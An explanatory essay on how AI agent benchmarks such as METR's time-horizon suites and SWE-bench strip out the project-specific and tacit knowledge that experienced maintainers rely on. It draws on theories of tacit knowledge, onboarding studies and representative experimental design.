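# Context dependence in AI benchmark tasks and the tacit knowledge of real projects

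## What task context is and how benchmarks measure task length

Task context is what people already know about a project when they start a task in it. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, mostly leave it out. A typical benchmark for agents (AI models with software that lets them use tools and take many steps on their own) consists of tasks that a skilled stranger could finish from the instructions alone. Employees and long-standing contributors to a software project rarely rely on instructions alone, so a high score on such tasks doesn't show how well an agent would do their jobs.

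Suppose a user reports a crash in a software package, and two equally skilled programmers try to fix it. One is the package's maintainer, who looks after it and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer has dealt with earlier bugs in the package, can guess at the cause, and knows which file to open. The maintainer also knows whether the organisation would rather have a quick patch or a thorough repair. The other programmer is a contractor hired for the day, who is new to the package and has only the report and the code. The contractor can work out the layout by reading the code and can test guesses about the cause, but can't learn from the code which kind of repair the organisation wants. Each programmer submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging it. The contractor may be asked to start again, even if the fix stops the crash, because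 it is the wrong kind of repair.

The outline of this example comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. A footnote in its appendix defines context as "information that experienced employees use to complete a task" that is "not explicitly in the task description or possessed by most external experts". Knowing Python is therefore not context, because competent outsiders know it too. A fact also stops being context once it is in the task description. If the bug report ended with "quick patch only, we are replacing this module in March", the stranger would know about the replacement too, and it would no longer be context.

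The amount of context a task needs depends partly on how much its author wrote down. On a low-context task, knowing the project beforehand helps little. For example, one of METR's tasks, which takes a person about 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files that come with the task. Someone who already knows the project is much faster or does a better job on a high-context task, such as the bug fix. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks usually need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

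METR's definition takes in three different things, and people who argue about context often run them together.

- **Information in the files.** The layout of the code is an example, and so is a record of old bugs if the project keeps one. A stranger pays for this information in reading time. An agent can read far faster, provided that it looks. Kwa and colleagues gave agents a task with a document explaining an unfamiliar programming interface, and told them that it was there. The agents typically began by guessing how the interface worked, and opened the document only after an error. Those were models from early 2025 and before, so the habit may have faded.
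- **Undocumented knowledge.** Somebody could write this down in a sentence or two and nobody has. The preference for a quick patch is of this sort. No amount of reading will turn it up, though a colleague could supply it in a minute if the agent had a colleague to ask.
- **Skill that resists being written down.** A maintainer may have a feel for which part of the code is fragile, or for what a clean solution looks like in this particular project, and be unable to give the rule behind it. How much working knowledge is really like this is an old dispute in theories of tacit knowledge.

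An agent would learn what is in the files by searching better, and it would learn the organisation's plans from a longer prompt. It isn't obvious that either would give it the maintainer's feel for the code.

### From human working time to a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI agents is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR reports this instead of the percentage of tasks the agent gets right. Context affects the measure through the way METR times people.

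The calculation starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 2025 paper used 170, ranging from picking out a shell script in a list of four file names (three seconds) to making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours). METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. All of them are scored automatically, which means that a program decides whether the answer is good enough. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. In the bug example, it is much easier for a program to check that the software no longer crashes than to check that the repair is the one the organisation wanted.

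METR then times skilled professionals, called baseliners, as they attempt the tasks in the same computing environment as the agents. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR pays them to take part, with bonuses for success and speed. They are experts in their field but new to the task, and they spend time orienting themselves even on tasks that need little context. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer.

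A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. Human times vary much more on the slow side than on the fast side, and the geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average. They discard failed attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a machine. Some got bored, and the pay scheme gave baseliners a reason to abandon a hard task early for one that would earn them more. Discarding failures makes a task look shorter than it is if only the quick or lucky finish. This bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

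The procedure has exceptions. Seven research-engineering tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent about that long. Many tasks have no usable human completion time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks and that a typical task had about four human attempts.

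Next the agents attempt every task several times (eight in the original paper, six now), and METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task, and *t* is how long the task takes humans. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each agent a slope β, which determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and a time horizon *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has a 50% chance of success.

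Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours. METR's method excludes the fourth and takes the geometric mean of the other three times. Their product is 216,000, whose cube root is 60, so *t* is 60 minutes (the ordinary average would be 70). Suppose also that an agent has a horizon *h* of 120 minutes and a slope β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of length counts as one step. The task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so *p* = σ(0.6), or about 65%. The same agent has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and about a 23% chance on an eight-hour task, which is two doublings beyond the horizon. If the required success rate were 80%, its horizon would drop to about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

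A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's odds of success also vary from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a machine.

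Nguyen and Fithian found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times used to calculate horizons are even less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but single horizons matter a great deal for the question of context because people translate them into hours of somebody's job.

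### Whose two hours

METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that someone with little or no prior context, "like a new hire or freelance contractor", could complete in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need less time. For the same reason, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work. It adds that its human times are probably overestimates, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs have much more context than its baseliners.

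If METR's tasks are low-context, an insider would gain little on them and the measured times should be about right. The times are overestimates only to the extent that some context survived the design, or that "equivalent work" means the messier job the task stands in for. Kwa and colleagues also note that their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make tasks look shorter. They do not say which effect is larger. The one direct comparison in their paper used a handful of METR's own programming jobs, which nobody had redesigned for outsiders. Maintainers finished these five to 18 times faster than contractors did.

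Task context matters more as time horizons grow. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had already cautioned in May that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A 16-hour task takes a newcomer two full working days. How long it would take someone who has been on the project for two years depends on two questions, which correspond to different parts of the formula.

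One question is whether missing context inflates the human times, *t*. Suppose that people who knew the project would do every task six times faster than the baseliners did. The 60-minute task in the example would become a ten-minute task, and the fitted horizon would fall from 120 minutes to 20, even though the agent's successes and failures would stay the same. A constant factor like this would not change the doubling time. But if insiders' advantage were greater on longer tasks, horizons measured in insiders' hours would also be growing more slowly than the published ones.

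The other question concerns *p*, and is whether the absence of context from benchmarks hides work that agents would fail. METR checked that a person could complete each of its tasks from the instructions, so its collection excludes jobs that depend on a fact nobody wrote down, and the fitted curve gives no direct evidence about them. Agents might still do as well on such jobs as an outsider's time would predict. In that case context matters only because it changes how long a task takes, and converting outsiders' hours to insiders' hours would account for it. But agents might do worse than that, and then no conversion of hours would correct the score. They might do worse because the outsider in the bug example can ask whether a quick patch will do, while an agent without that option has to guess.

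## Theories of tacit knowledge and what they predict about project work

Some of a maintainer's knowledge, such as a feel for fragile code, may be impossible to put into words. The best-known statement of that possibility is "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins its argument with physical skills. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and some ride well with a wrong idea of how they do it. They attend to the ride and rely on many small movements that they don't attend to. Polanyi thought expert judgement works the same way. A medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but has to learn what the disease looks like by seeing patients.

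Polanyi accepted that analysis can make some of this knowledge explicit. Motion studies identify the movements that make up a skill, and trainers can use the results, but the learner always has to put the movements together. In the bug example, the maintainer might warn the contractor that a certain file is fragile, but the contractor would probably have to see a few changes go wrong there before knowing which sort to avoid.

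People also fail to tell each other things they could easily explain. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, therefore divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if they tried. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of the book, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. The quick-patch preference is of this kind, as is undocumented knowledge generally. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle, and hardly matters for software. Collective tacit knowledge is a grasp of what a group accepts. In Collins's example, a martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but only the group's criteria make that move wrong. A project's idea of a clean solution is a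 plausible equivalent in software.

Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". All three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner. In Collins's study of scientists learning to build a new type of laser, much of the knowledge they lacked was relational, yet they had to get it from people who already had it. A newcomer may therefore have to ask a colleague for something that could have been written down.

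### The theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that a programming team's main product is its understanding of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why the code is written the way it is. They can also see how best to change the program when needs change.

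Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B had the annotated code, a good deal of written design discussion, and group A's advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that didn't use the compiler's existing facilities and would have ruined its simplicity. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

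The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so a missing document can't explain group B's mistakes. Group B failed to recognise that a new requirement resembled something the compiler could already handle. Naur believed that nobody can reduce this kind of recognition to rules, and concluded that new programmers must work closely with people who have the theory. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

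A few cases from Naur's own experience and from acquaintances are thin evidence for such a large claim. Group B did get the compiler it wanted, and nobody knows what it would have managed with the documents and another six months. These doubts don't undermine Naur's more modest observation that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all of them correct if one looks only at what the program does. An automatic test of the program's behaviour would accept them all, but only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design and which are patches that make later changes harder.

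### What newcomers to software projects lack

Studies of newcomers suggest how much of this knowledge people need and how they get it. For *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had joined 18 ongoing IBM projects, nearly all within the previous year. Most were experienced developers. Each drew a sketch of the project for an imagined colleague and then talked for an hour by telephone.

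Newcomers took between a week and two months to get a working set of tools, partly because they were waiting for permissions or following out-of-date instructions. Most of their tasks depended on the detailed design of particular components, which was often the least documented part. They asked questions, looked for examples and used trial and error. One developer was working on a bug report when a colleague explained that the behavior was intentional because a standard required it. A contractor with only the report might have changed the feature and broken compliance with the standard.

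Where a team kept detailed histories of its bugs and code changes, newcomers used them to work out why the code was as it was, but they couldn't do this when an entry read only "Bug Fixed". Real projects evidently contain some low-context tasks too, since one participant delivered a bug fix at the end of the first day, and another did so in the first week without having used the programming language before.

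*A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) draws on interviews with 32 developers who had recently joined a team and 15 managers who had recently gained a new team member. It cites earlier findings that settling in can take over six months, even for developers who move within the same company. These developers already know the company's general rules, so much of what they lack must be specific to the team or the product. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024), which surveyed about 100 practitioners, lists unclear or incomplete documentation and not knowing where to start among the barriers for newcomers.

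These studies rely mostly on what people remember and report, and they don't time newcomers and insiders on the same work. The months also include activities that have little to do with tacit knowledge, such as waiting for a password or getting to know colleagues. An agent whose operators give it a working environment skips some of these, which complicates any forecast that treats an agent as a new employee.

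### Sampling tasks as well as people

A benchmark can show the importance of what newcomers lack only if some of its tasks require it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956) argued more generally, in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, that psychologists took care to test enough people but paid little attention to how many situations they tested them in. One of his examples is a 1927 study in which Gaskill, Fenton and Porter tested whether 274 judges could tell the intelligence of 12 children from photographs. With so many judges, the study could show fairly reliably how another group would rate the same photographs, but it could show much less about how well anyone would judge other children. Brunswik thought that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, since people are probably more alike than situations are.

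Brunswik's remedy, *representative design*, was to sample situations from the world to which the researcher wants to generalise. The underlying rule, which Hammond (1998) gives in *Representative Design*, is that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. For an agent benchmark, the situations are the tasks. Running an agent six times instead of once on each of METR's 228 tasks gives a better estimate of how it does on those tasks, and adding another 228 self-contained tasks would give a better estimate for self-contained tasks. Researchers would learn little from either about how the agent does on jobs that depend on knowing the project.

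Hammond reports two common objections to sampling situations. The first is that nobody can do it properly because the full set of situations is unclear. Hammond suggests starting with a theory of which features would change the result, and sampling across those. If Naur is right, dependence on project knowledge is such a feature, so a benchmark should include tasks that need a lot of it and tasks that need little. The second objection is that experimenters often don't want to generalise beyond the experiment. A benchmark designer can reasonably take this position too, but then can't use the score to make claims about somebody's job. Hammond also dislikes claims that an experiment reflects "real life", because they don't specify which features are supposed to match.

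Brunswik's complaint is mainly about *external validity*, whether a result holds in the settings people care about. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Wells and Windschitl stress in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that too narrow a set of materials can threaten both. If the same man plays the "confident speaker" throughout an experiment, the audience may be reacting to his accent rather than his confidence.

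Suppose a designer turns the crash report into a benchmark task by adding "quick patch only" and a program that checks whether the crash has stopped, and an agent succeeds on 80% of such tasks. There is reason to doubt that this score measures "bug-fixing ability", which is a question of construct validity, because the designer has already made one of the decisions that fixing the bug involves. Renaming the score "ability to carry out a specified repair" would resolve that doubt. But it would not help predict whether the agent would also succeed on 80% of bug reports as users send them in, without the added line, which is a question of external validity.

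The human times raise the same doubt about construct validity, because a baseliner's hour measures unfamiliarity as well as work.

### Four predictions

Taken together, the theories and the newcomer studies suggest four things that tests could confirm or refute.

1. Outsiders pay a start-up cost. They should be slower than equally skilled insiders, and should speed up on later tasks in the same project. If they were just as slow on the tenth task as on the first, the gap would more likely come from skill than from context.
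2. Written documents recover only part of the gap. Good notes should help outsiders, because some of what they lack is relational, but Naur would expect insiders to stay ahead. Notes that brought outsiders fully level would count against Naur. Tests of repository instruction files, which are guides for agents stored with the code, bear on this prediction.
3. Insiders apply standards that outsiders miss. Maintainers should reject some changes that pass every automatic test, and should largely agree with each other about which ones. If two maintainers of the same project disagreed as often as two strangers, the "standards" would look more like personal taste.
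4. The loss depends on how much of the context is recorded. Outsiders and agents should lose less in a project with detailed bug histories than in one that settles things in conversation.

The time an outsider needs to learn a project affects whether time horizons look different when measured in insiders' hours. Suppose learning the project takes three hours. A job that takes an insider one hour would take an outsider four, or four times as long, while a 12-hour job would take 15 hours, only 1.25 times as long. A one-off delay therefore matters less as tasks grow. But if outsiders keep running into unfamiliar code, the ratio could stay the same, or even rise if long tasks draw on more of the project's history. Naur's account gives some reason to expect recurring delays, since every design decision requires the theory, but it doesn't estimate their size.

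### What an agent could recover by reading

Much so-called tacit knowledge may be undocumented, or buried in a document that nobody has time to find. If so, an agent that can read every file, bug report and message in an organisation might recover most of it in minutes. The IBM newcomers' use of bug histories and Collins's account of relational knowledge both support this objection.

Agents can also find things out by experiment. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes how an agent writes a small program to query an unfamiliar service, looks at the reply, and turns what it has learned into lasting code. In a collection of 29,260 records of agents at work, about a quarter of the lines of code were such probes. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, concluding from Naur that a model can't learn a program's theory, so the programmer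 has to carry it. Monperrus's approach works for knowledge that an agent can check by running code. An agent can't discover this way that the organisation plans to replace the module in March, unless someone has recorded the plan where a program can find it.

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. An agent given programming tasks in specialised projects solved 19.1% of them. Supplying all the existing code that a correct answer depends on raised this to only about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of the project knowledge behind that code gave a relative gain of just 4.8%.

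In one failed task, the agent had to set up a search system. The project wrapped every search query in a standard template, and the stored documents needed the same template to match the queries. Nobody had written this requirement down. The agent left the template off the documents, failed every test, and showed no sign of suspecting that it had missed anything.

Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge tacit, but in Collins's terms it looks relational, because they can state the missing rule in a sentence and the code that handled queries already followed it. Their remedy also suggests that the knowledge was recoverable. They had the agent practise by rewriting other functions in the project, showed it where its results differed from the originals, and saved the lessons for later tasks. This beat the best competing method by 16.7% in relative terms. Their preliminary tests used DeepSeek-V3.2,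 and stronger models may spot such conventions unaided. Still, an agent can clearly have access to a file without seeing what follows from it.

The objection therefore applies to relational knowledge that has left some trace in the records, provided the agent knows to look, but not to relational knowledge that exists only in people's heads.

An agent might be able to acquire collective knowledge even if, as Collins claims, nobody can yet spell it out. Naur compared a programmer's sense of similarity to recognising a face, which people can't reduce to criteria either. Computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, and an agent might learn a project's standards in the same way, from years of accepted and rejected pull requests. That would require a long enough record and standards that don't change much. If the team decided this morning to stop accepting quick patches, the agent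 would learn the wrong rule from the old pull requests.

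## How and why benchmark designers remove context

An agent might learn a project's standards from old pull requests, but the best-known benchmarks would hardly measure whether it had, because their designers try to avoid tasks that depend on such knowledge. They remove noise that nobody would want in a test, but also knowledge that a maintainer has and a contractor lacks. Someone who doesn't know the project would find it hard to tell the two apart.

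### METR's three suites

METR's time horizons are based on three sets of tasks, which differ mainly in length. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the 2025 paper. An HCAST task typically consists of instructions (from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs), some starter files, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues describe tasks that range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. An agent working on the PyTorch bug has to find its way around a large codebase, but it doesn't have to know what PyTorch's maintainers are planning.

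RE-Bench consists of seven eight-hour research-engineering tasks. In one, the agent receives a language model with one part scrambled and must restore as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, the agent writes a program for a graphics chip, and faster programs score higher. The agent can choose its own method, but the designers have already chosen the goal and the scoring formula. On a real research project, researchers often have to decide what to measure.

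SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. In one task, people choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the options is "credentials.txt". METR timed its own staff from after they had read the general instructions until they answered, because it wanted to time a single step without the work of acquiring context. In one group of tasks, people choose which team at a company should investigate an alert. An employee would usually know this from working there, but a SWAA question has to make sense to somebody who has never heard of the company.

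METR's stated aim in all three suites was to isolate a unit of work that someone can reliably finish within a time limit. Low context was mostly a consequence of that. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which the tasks differ from real work:

- A program scores every task.
- No task involves working with or against other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake heavily.
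- The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

The second and fifth items are the most relevant to context. An agent has no colleague to tell it about the organisation's plans, and those plans don't change while it works.

### One issue's path through SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from repairs that real projects have already made. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each task, the agent gets an *issue*, which is a bug report or feature request, and the code as it stood before the repair. It has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

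In one of the issues, a user of scikit-learn, another machine-learning library, noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The maintainers decided to phase out the setting rather than make it work or explain why it didn't. The pull request that resolved the issue made the function display a warning whenever anyone used the setting, and added a test that checks the warning's exact wording, including the version in which support for the setting would end.

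The pull request met all the conditions for becoming a task. The maintainers had merged it, it was linked to an issue, and it changed a test file. When Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests, at least one failed before the fix and passed after it. Only 229 of scikit-learn's 15,159 pull requests qualified, and only 2,294 of the 93,139 overall.

Agents see the issue and any comments posted on it before work on the pull request began. Jimenez and colleagues leave out later comments because they might reveal the solution. In this case the maintainers settled the wording of the warning in a discussion of the pull request, so the agent never sees that discussion. Such discussions often contain both the reasons for a decision and the answer to the task, so it is hard to supply the reasons without the answer.

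OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this task as an example of one that would be nearly impossible for an agent. To find others like it, OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers check 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either criterion, or if it had another major flaw.

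| Problem | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| Vague issue description | 38.3% |
| Tests that may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| Removed for either problem or another major flaw | 68.3% |

The first two figures add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of the tasks were removed, so at least 31% must have had both problems. This means that at least four in five of the vague issues also had unfair tests. The scikit-learn task shows why the two problems occur together, since its issue left several responses open and its test accepted only one.

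About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. It acknowledged that the strict rule probably removed some good tasks. GPT-4o, run with the best available supporting software, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the new set's larger share of easy tasks couldn't fully explain the rise. It took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. That is a reasonable reading, but scores would have risen in the same way if some of the removed tasks were impossible only for outsiders. The developers who rated the tasks had time to familiarise themselves with each codebase but weren't necessarily experts in it. An issue that looked too vague to solve to them may have been clear to a maintainer, and it's impossible to tell from their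 ratings how often this happened.

### Rewriting the issue

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, kept more complicated changes by rewriting their descriptions. For each task, people gathered what they could from issue discussions, pull requests and commit messages, and turned it into a problem statement and a list of requirements. They also supplied function names where the tests expected particular ones.

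One task is to add Google Books as a source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements list files to change and give the internal web address that the code must use. They also state that the program should log a warning and skip a book if Google Books returns more than one match for it. A regular contributor to Open Library might know the address or ask a colleague for it. Deng and colleagues included the address because an agent would have no other way of knowing it.

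Deng and colleagues also tested two models without the requirements and function names. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to agents producing a wider range of solutions without these details, including valid ones that the tests reject. For example, an agent that picks its own name for a function can fail even if it understood the task. The experiment doesn't separate these failures from real misunderstandings.

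Deng and colleagues accept that real tasks can be under-specified. They say their standard test measures whether a model can implement a repair "after being given significant details", rather than whether it can resolve ambiguity.

Neither removing nor rewriting tasks has worked very well. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which amounts to 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue.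 Another task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a newer collection, excludes pull requests linked to several issues.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of its tasks and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" in Django, a tool for building websites. The issue didn't explicitly include this requirement, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained the setting's name and roughly which version of Django had introduced it, both recalled from training. An agent working on a famous open-source project may therefore have information that a human newcomer would lack, even though the benchmark is designed as if both were new to the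 project.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. It attributes the problem to the source material, which people wrote for each other, "often through long back-and-forths between maintainers and contributors". The issue, the final code and the tests all come from that exchange, and they don't always match once a benchmark designer separates them from it.

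### The reasons for trimming

A failed attempt reveals little about an agent if nobody could have done the task. METR therefore had a person complete each of its tasks at least once, and its own staff did many of these checks. The need to show that a task is possible is a strong reason to test it on people, but a weaker reason to test it only on people new to the project, because a maintainer's success would also show that it was possible.

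The case for using people who are new to a project has more to do with fairness. METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools. If a maintainer knew about a plan to replace a module and the agent didn't, comparing their results would partly measure who had been told. But a designer could also make the comparison fair by telling both about the plan, rather than neither.

Automatic scoring probably has the greatest effect on what a benchmark can include. METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for task writers, lists examples of unsuitable tasks and what to use instead, and three of these examples show what tends to get lost.

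| Original task | METR's objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Create a video game that people can play | Someone has to score it by hand | Create a payment system that passes automated tests |
| Monitor a large company's network and detect an attack | It needs many virtual machines | Work out from the network's logs when and how an attack happened |
| Persuade someone playing a crime victim to send Bitcoin | It needs a person for every run | Build a fake website that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange |

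Building the payment system takes programming skill, but nobody has to decide whether it is fun. The logs cover events that are already over, which an analyst would otherwise have to follow as they happened, and the fake website has no victim who might become suspicious. These tasks leave out a lot, but METR has a practical reason to accept that. Evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs, and grading them all by hand would be slow. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks with expert graders, such as those in its GDPval benchmark, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

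Timing people on tasks is expensive too. The human attempts behind METR's 2025 paper took 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues suggest that new employees finish settling in after about a month, or 167 working hours. Paying three people to get to know one project that well would take about 500 hours, a fifth of METR's total, before any of them started a task. The cost per task would fall if the same three people then did dozens of tasks on that project. METR could also hire people who already work on it, though a small project may not have three of them. Either way, the benchmark would cover fewer projects for the same money. In its guide, METR avoids this expense by asking for tasks that would take six to eight hours for a decent engineer who knows the programming language and tools "but not the particular codebase".

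Designers also want a task to be the same every time they run it. METR prefers to run copies of online services on the test machine, in case the real ones change, and to avoid tasks that involve other people. If an organisation changed its policy on quick patches between two runs, a difference in scores might come from the new policy rather than from a better agent. However, a designer could keep the task repeatable by including a fixed policy in a folder of old messages, and the agent would still have to find the policy and see that it mattered.

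Companies' private data can be hard to share. Deng and colleagues bought 18 private codebases from start-ups but can't release them for legal reasons, so other researchers can see the scores but can't inspect the tasks. Internal messages and plans would presumably be even harder to obtain. Most benchmarks therefore use public projects. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues chose popular ones, partly because these tend to have extensive documentation and clear guidelines for contributors. If outsiders are at less of a disadvantage when a project records more of its context, as theories of tacit knowledge predict, they should be at relatively little disadvantage on the projects in SWE-bench.

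Despite most of these reasons, a designer could still include context by writing it down, freezing it and giving it to everyone, but this takes more work than choosing a task that doesn't need it. And if Naur was right, even the best notes would leave out some of what a maintainer knows.

### Which tasks disappear

Each of SWE-bench's selection conditions has a practical purpose, but together they probably screen out work that depends on context. Because maintainers merged every pull request in the benchmark, an agent never has to recognise that a requested change conflicts with the project's plans. Requiring a written issue may exclude changes that colleagues agreed on in a meeting, and requiring new tests may exclude design improvements whose value is a matter of judgement. The developers who checked the tasks for SWE-bench Verified then removed many of the issues that were hard to understand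 without knowing the project.

Nobody has counted how many tasks were removed for these reasons, and many were removed for technical ones. In most projects, about half of the candidate tasks failed when Jimenez and colleagues tried to install the software and run the tests. The small fraction of pull requests that survives therefore doesn't measure how much real work depends on context.

Newer collections use similar rules on a much larger scale. *daVinci-Env* (2026) leaves out pull requests without a described issue because they don't specify the task well enough. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests. Requiring a linked issue as well as tests cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten, so its designers created more tasks by generating a description from each pull request and its code. A description based on the finished code may well include decisions that the original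 programmer had to work out.

Suppose the maintainers in the contractor example fixed the crash with a quick patch because they planned to replace the module. If the crash report became a benchmark task, an agent would not score higher for knowing that they wanted a quick patch. If the test checks only that the crash has stopped, the task stays in the benchmark, but a thorough repair also passes. If the test accepts only the quick patch, reviewers should remove the task as unfair. If someone adds "quick patch only" to the description, the agent no longer needs to know the preference beforehand.

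Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the tasks left after filtering. Bug fixes made up 87% of them. The developers who checked the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase could finish about 90% of them within an hour, though METR's baseliners took much longer on some of the easiest. Brand and Denain believe the selection process favours small, isolated bugs, and that the checks also removed issues that "might have been solvable with more context". They regard the filtering as necessary, but call the result "a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding".

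### The case for removing context

The designers' best defence is that a vague task may measure luck. An agent given the scikit-learn issue would have failed if it had made the "copy" setting work, which was a sensible response, or if it had phased the setting out with a slightly different warning. To pass, it would have had to guess the maintainers' exact words or remember them from training. METR's *Bounty*, an early call for tasks, asked for ones on which success or failure would be "a real indication of ability". By that standard, removing the scikit-learn task makes the score a better measure of a narrower skill, repairing clearly described bugs. GPT-5.2's success on the nearly impossible tasks supports this argument, since some of those points evidently came from memory.

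The argument works best for details that were arbitrary even within the project, such as the exact wording of the warning, which no maintainer could have predicted before the discussion. But someone who knew how scikit-learn usually deals with settings that do nothing might well have expected the decision to phase out the setting. A single test checked both the decision and the wording, so a designer who removes the task because of the wording also removes the check on the decision.

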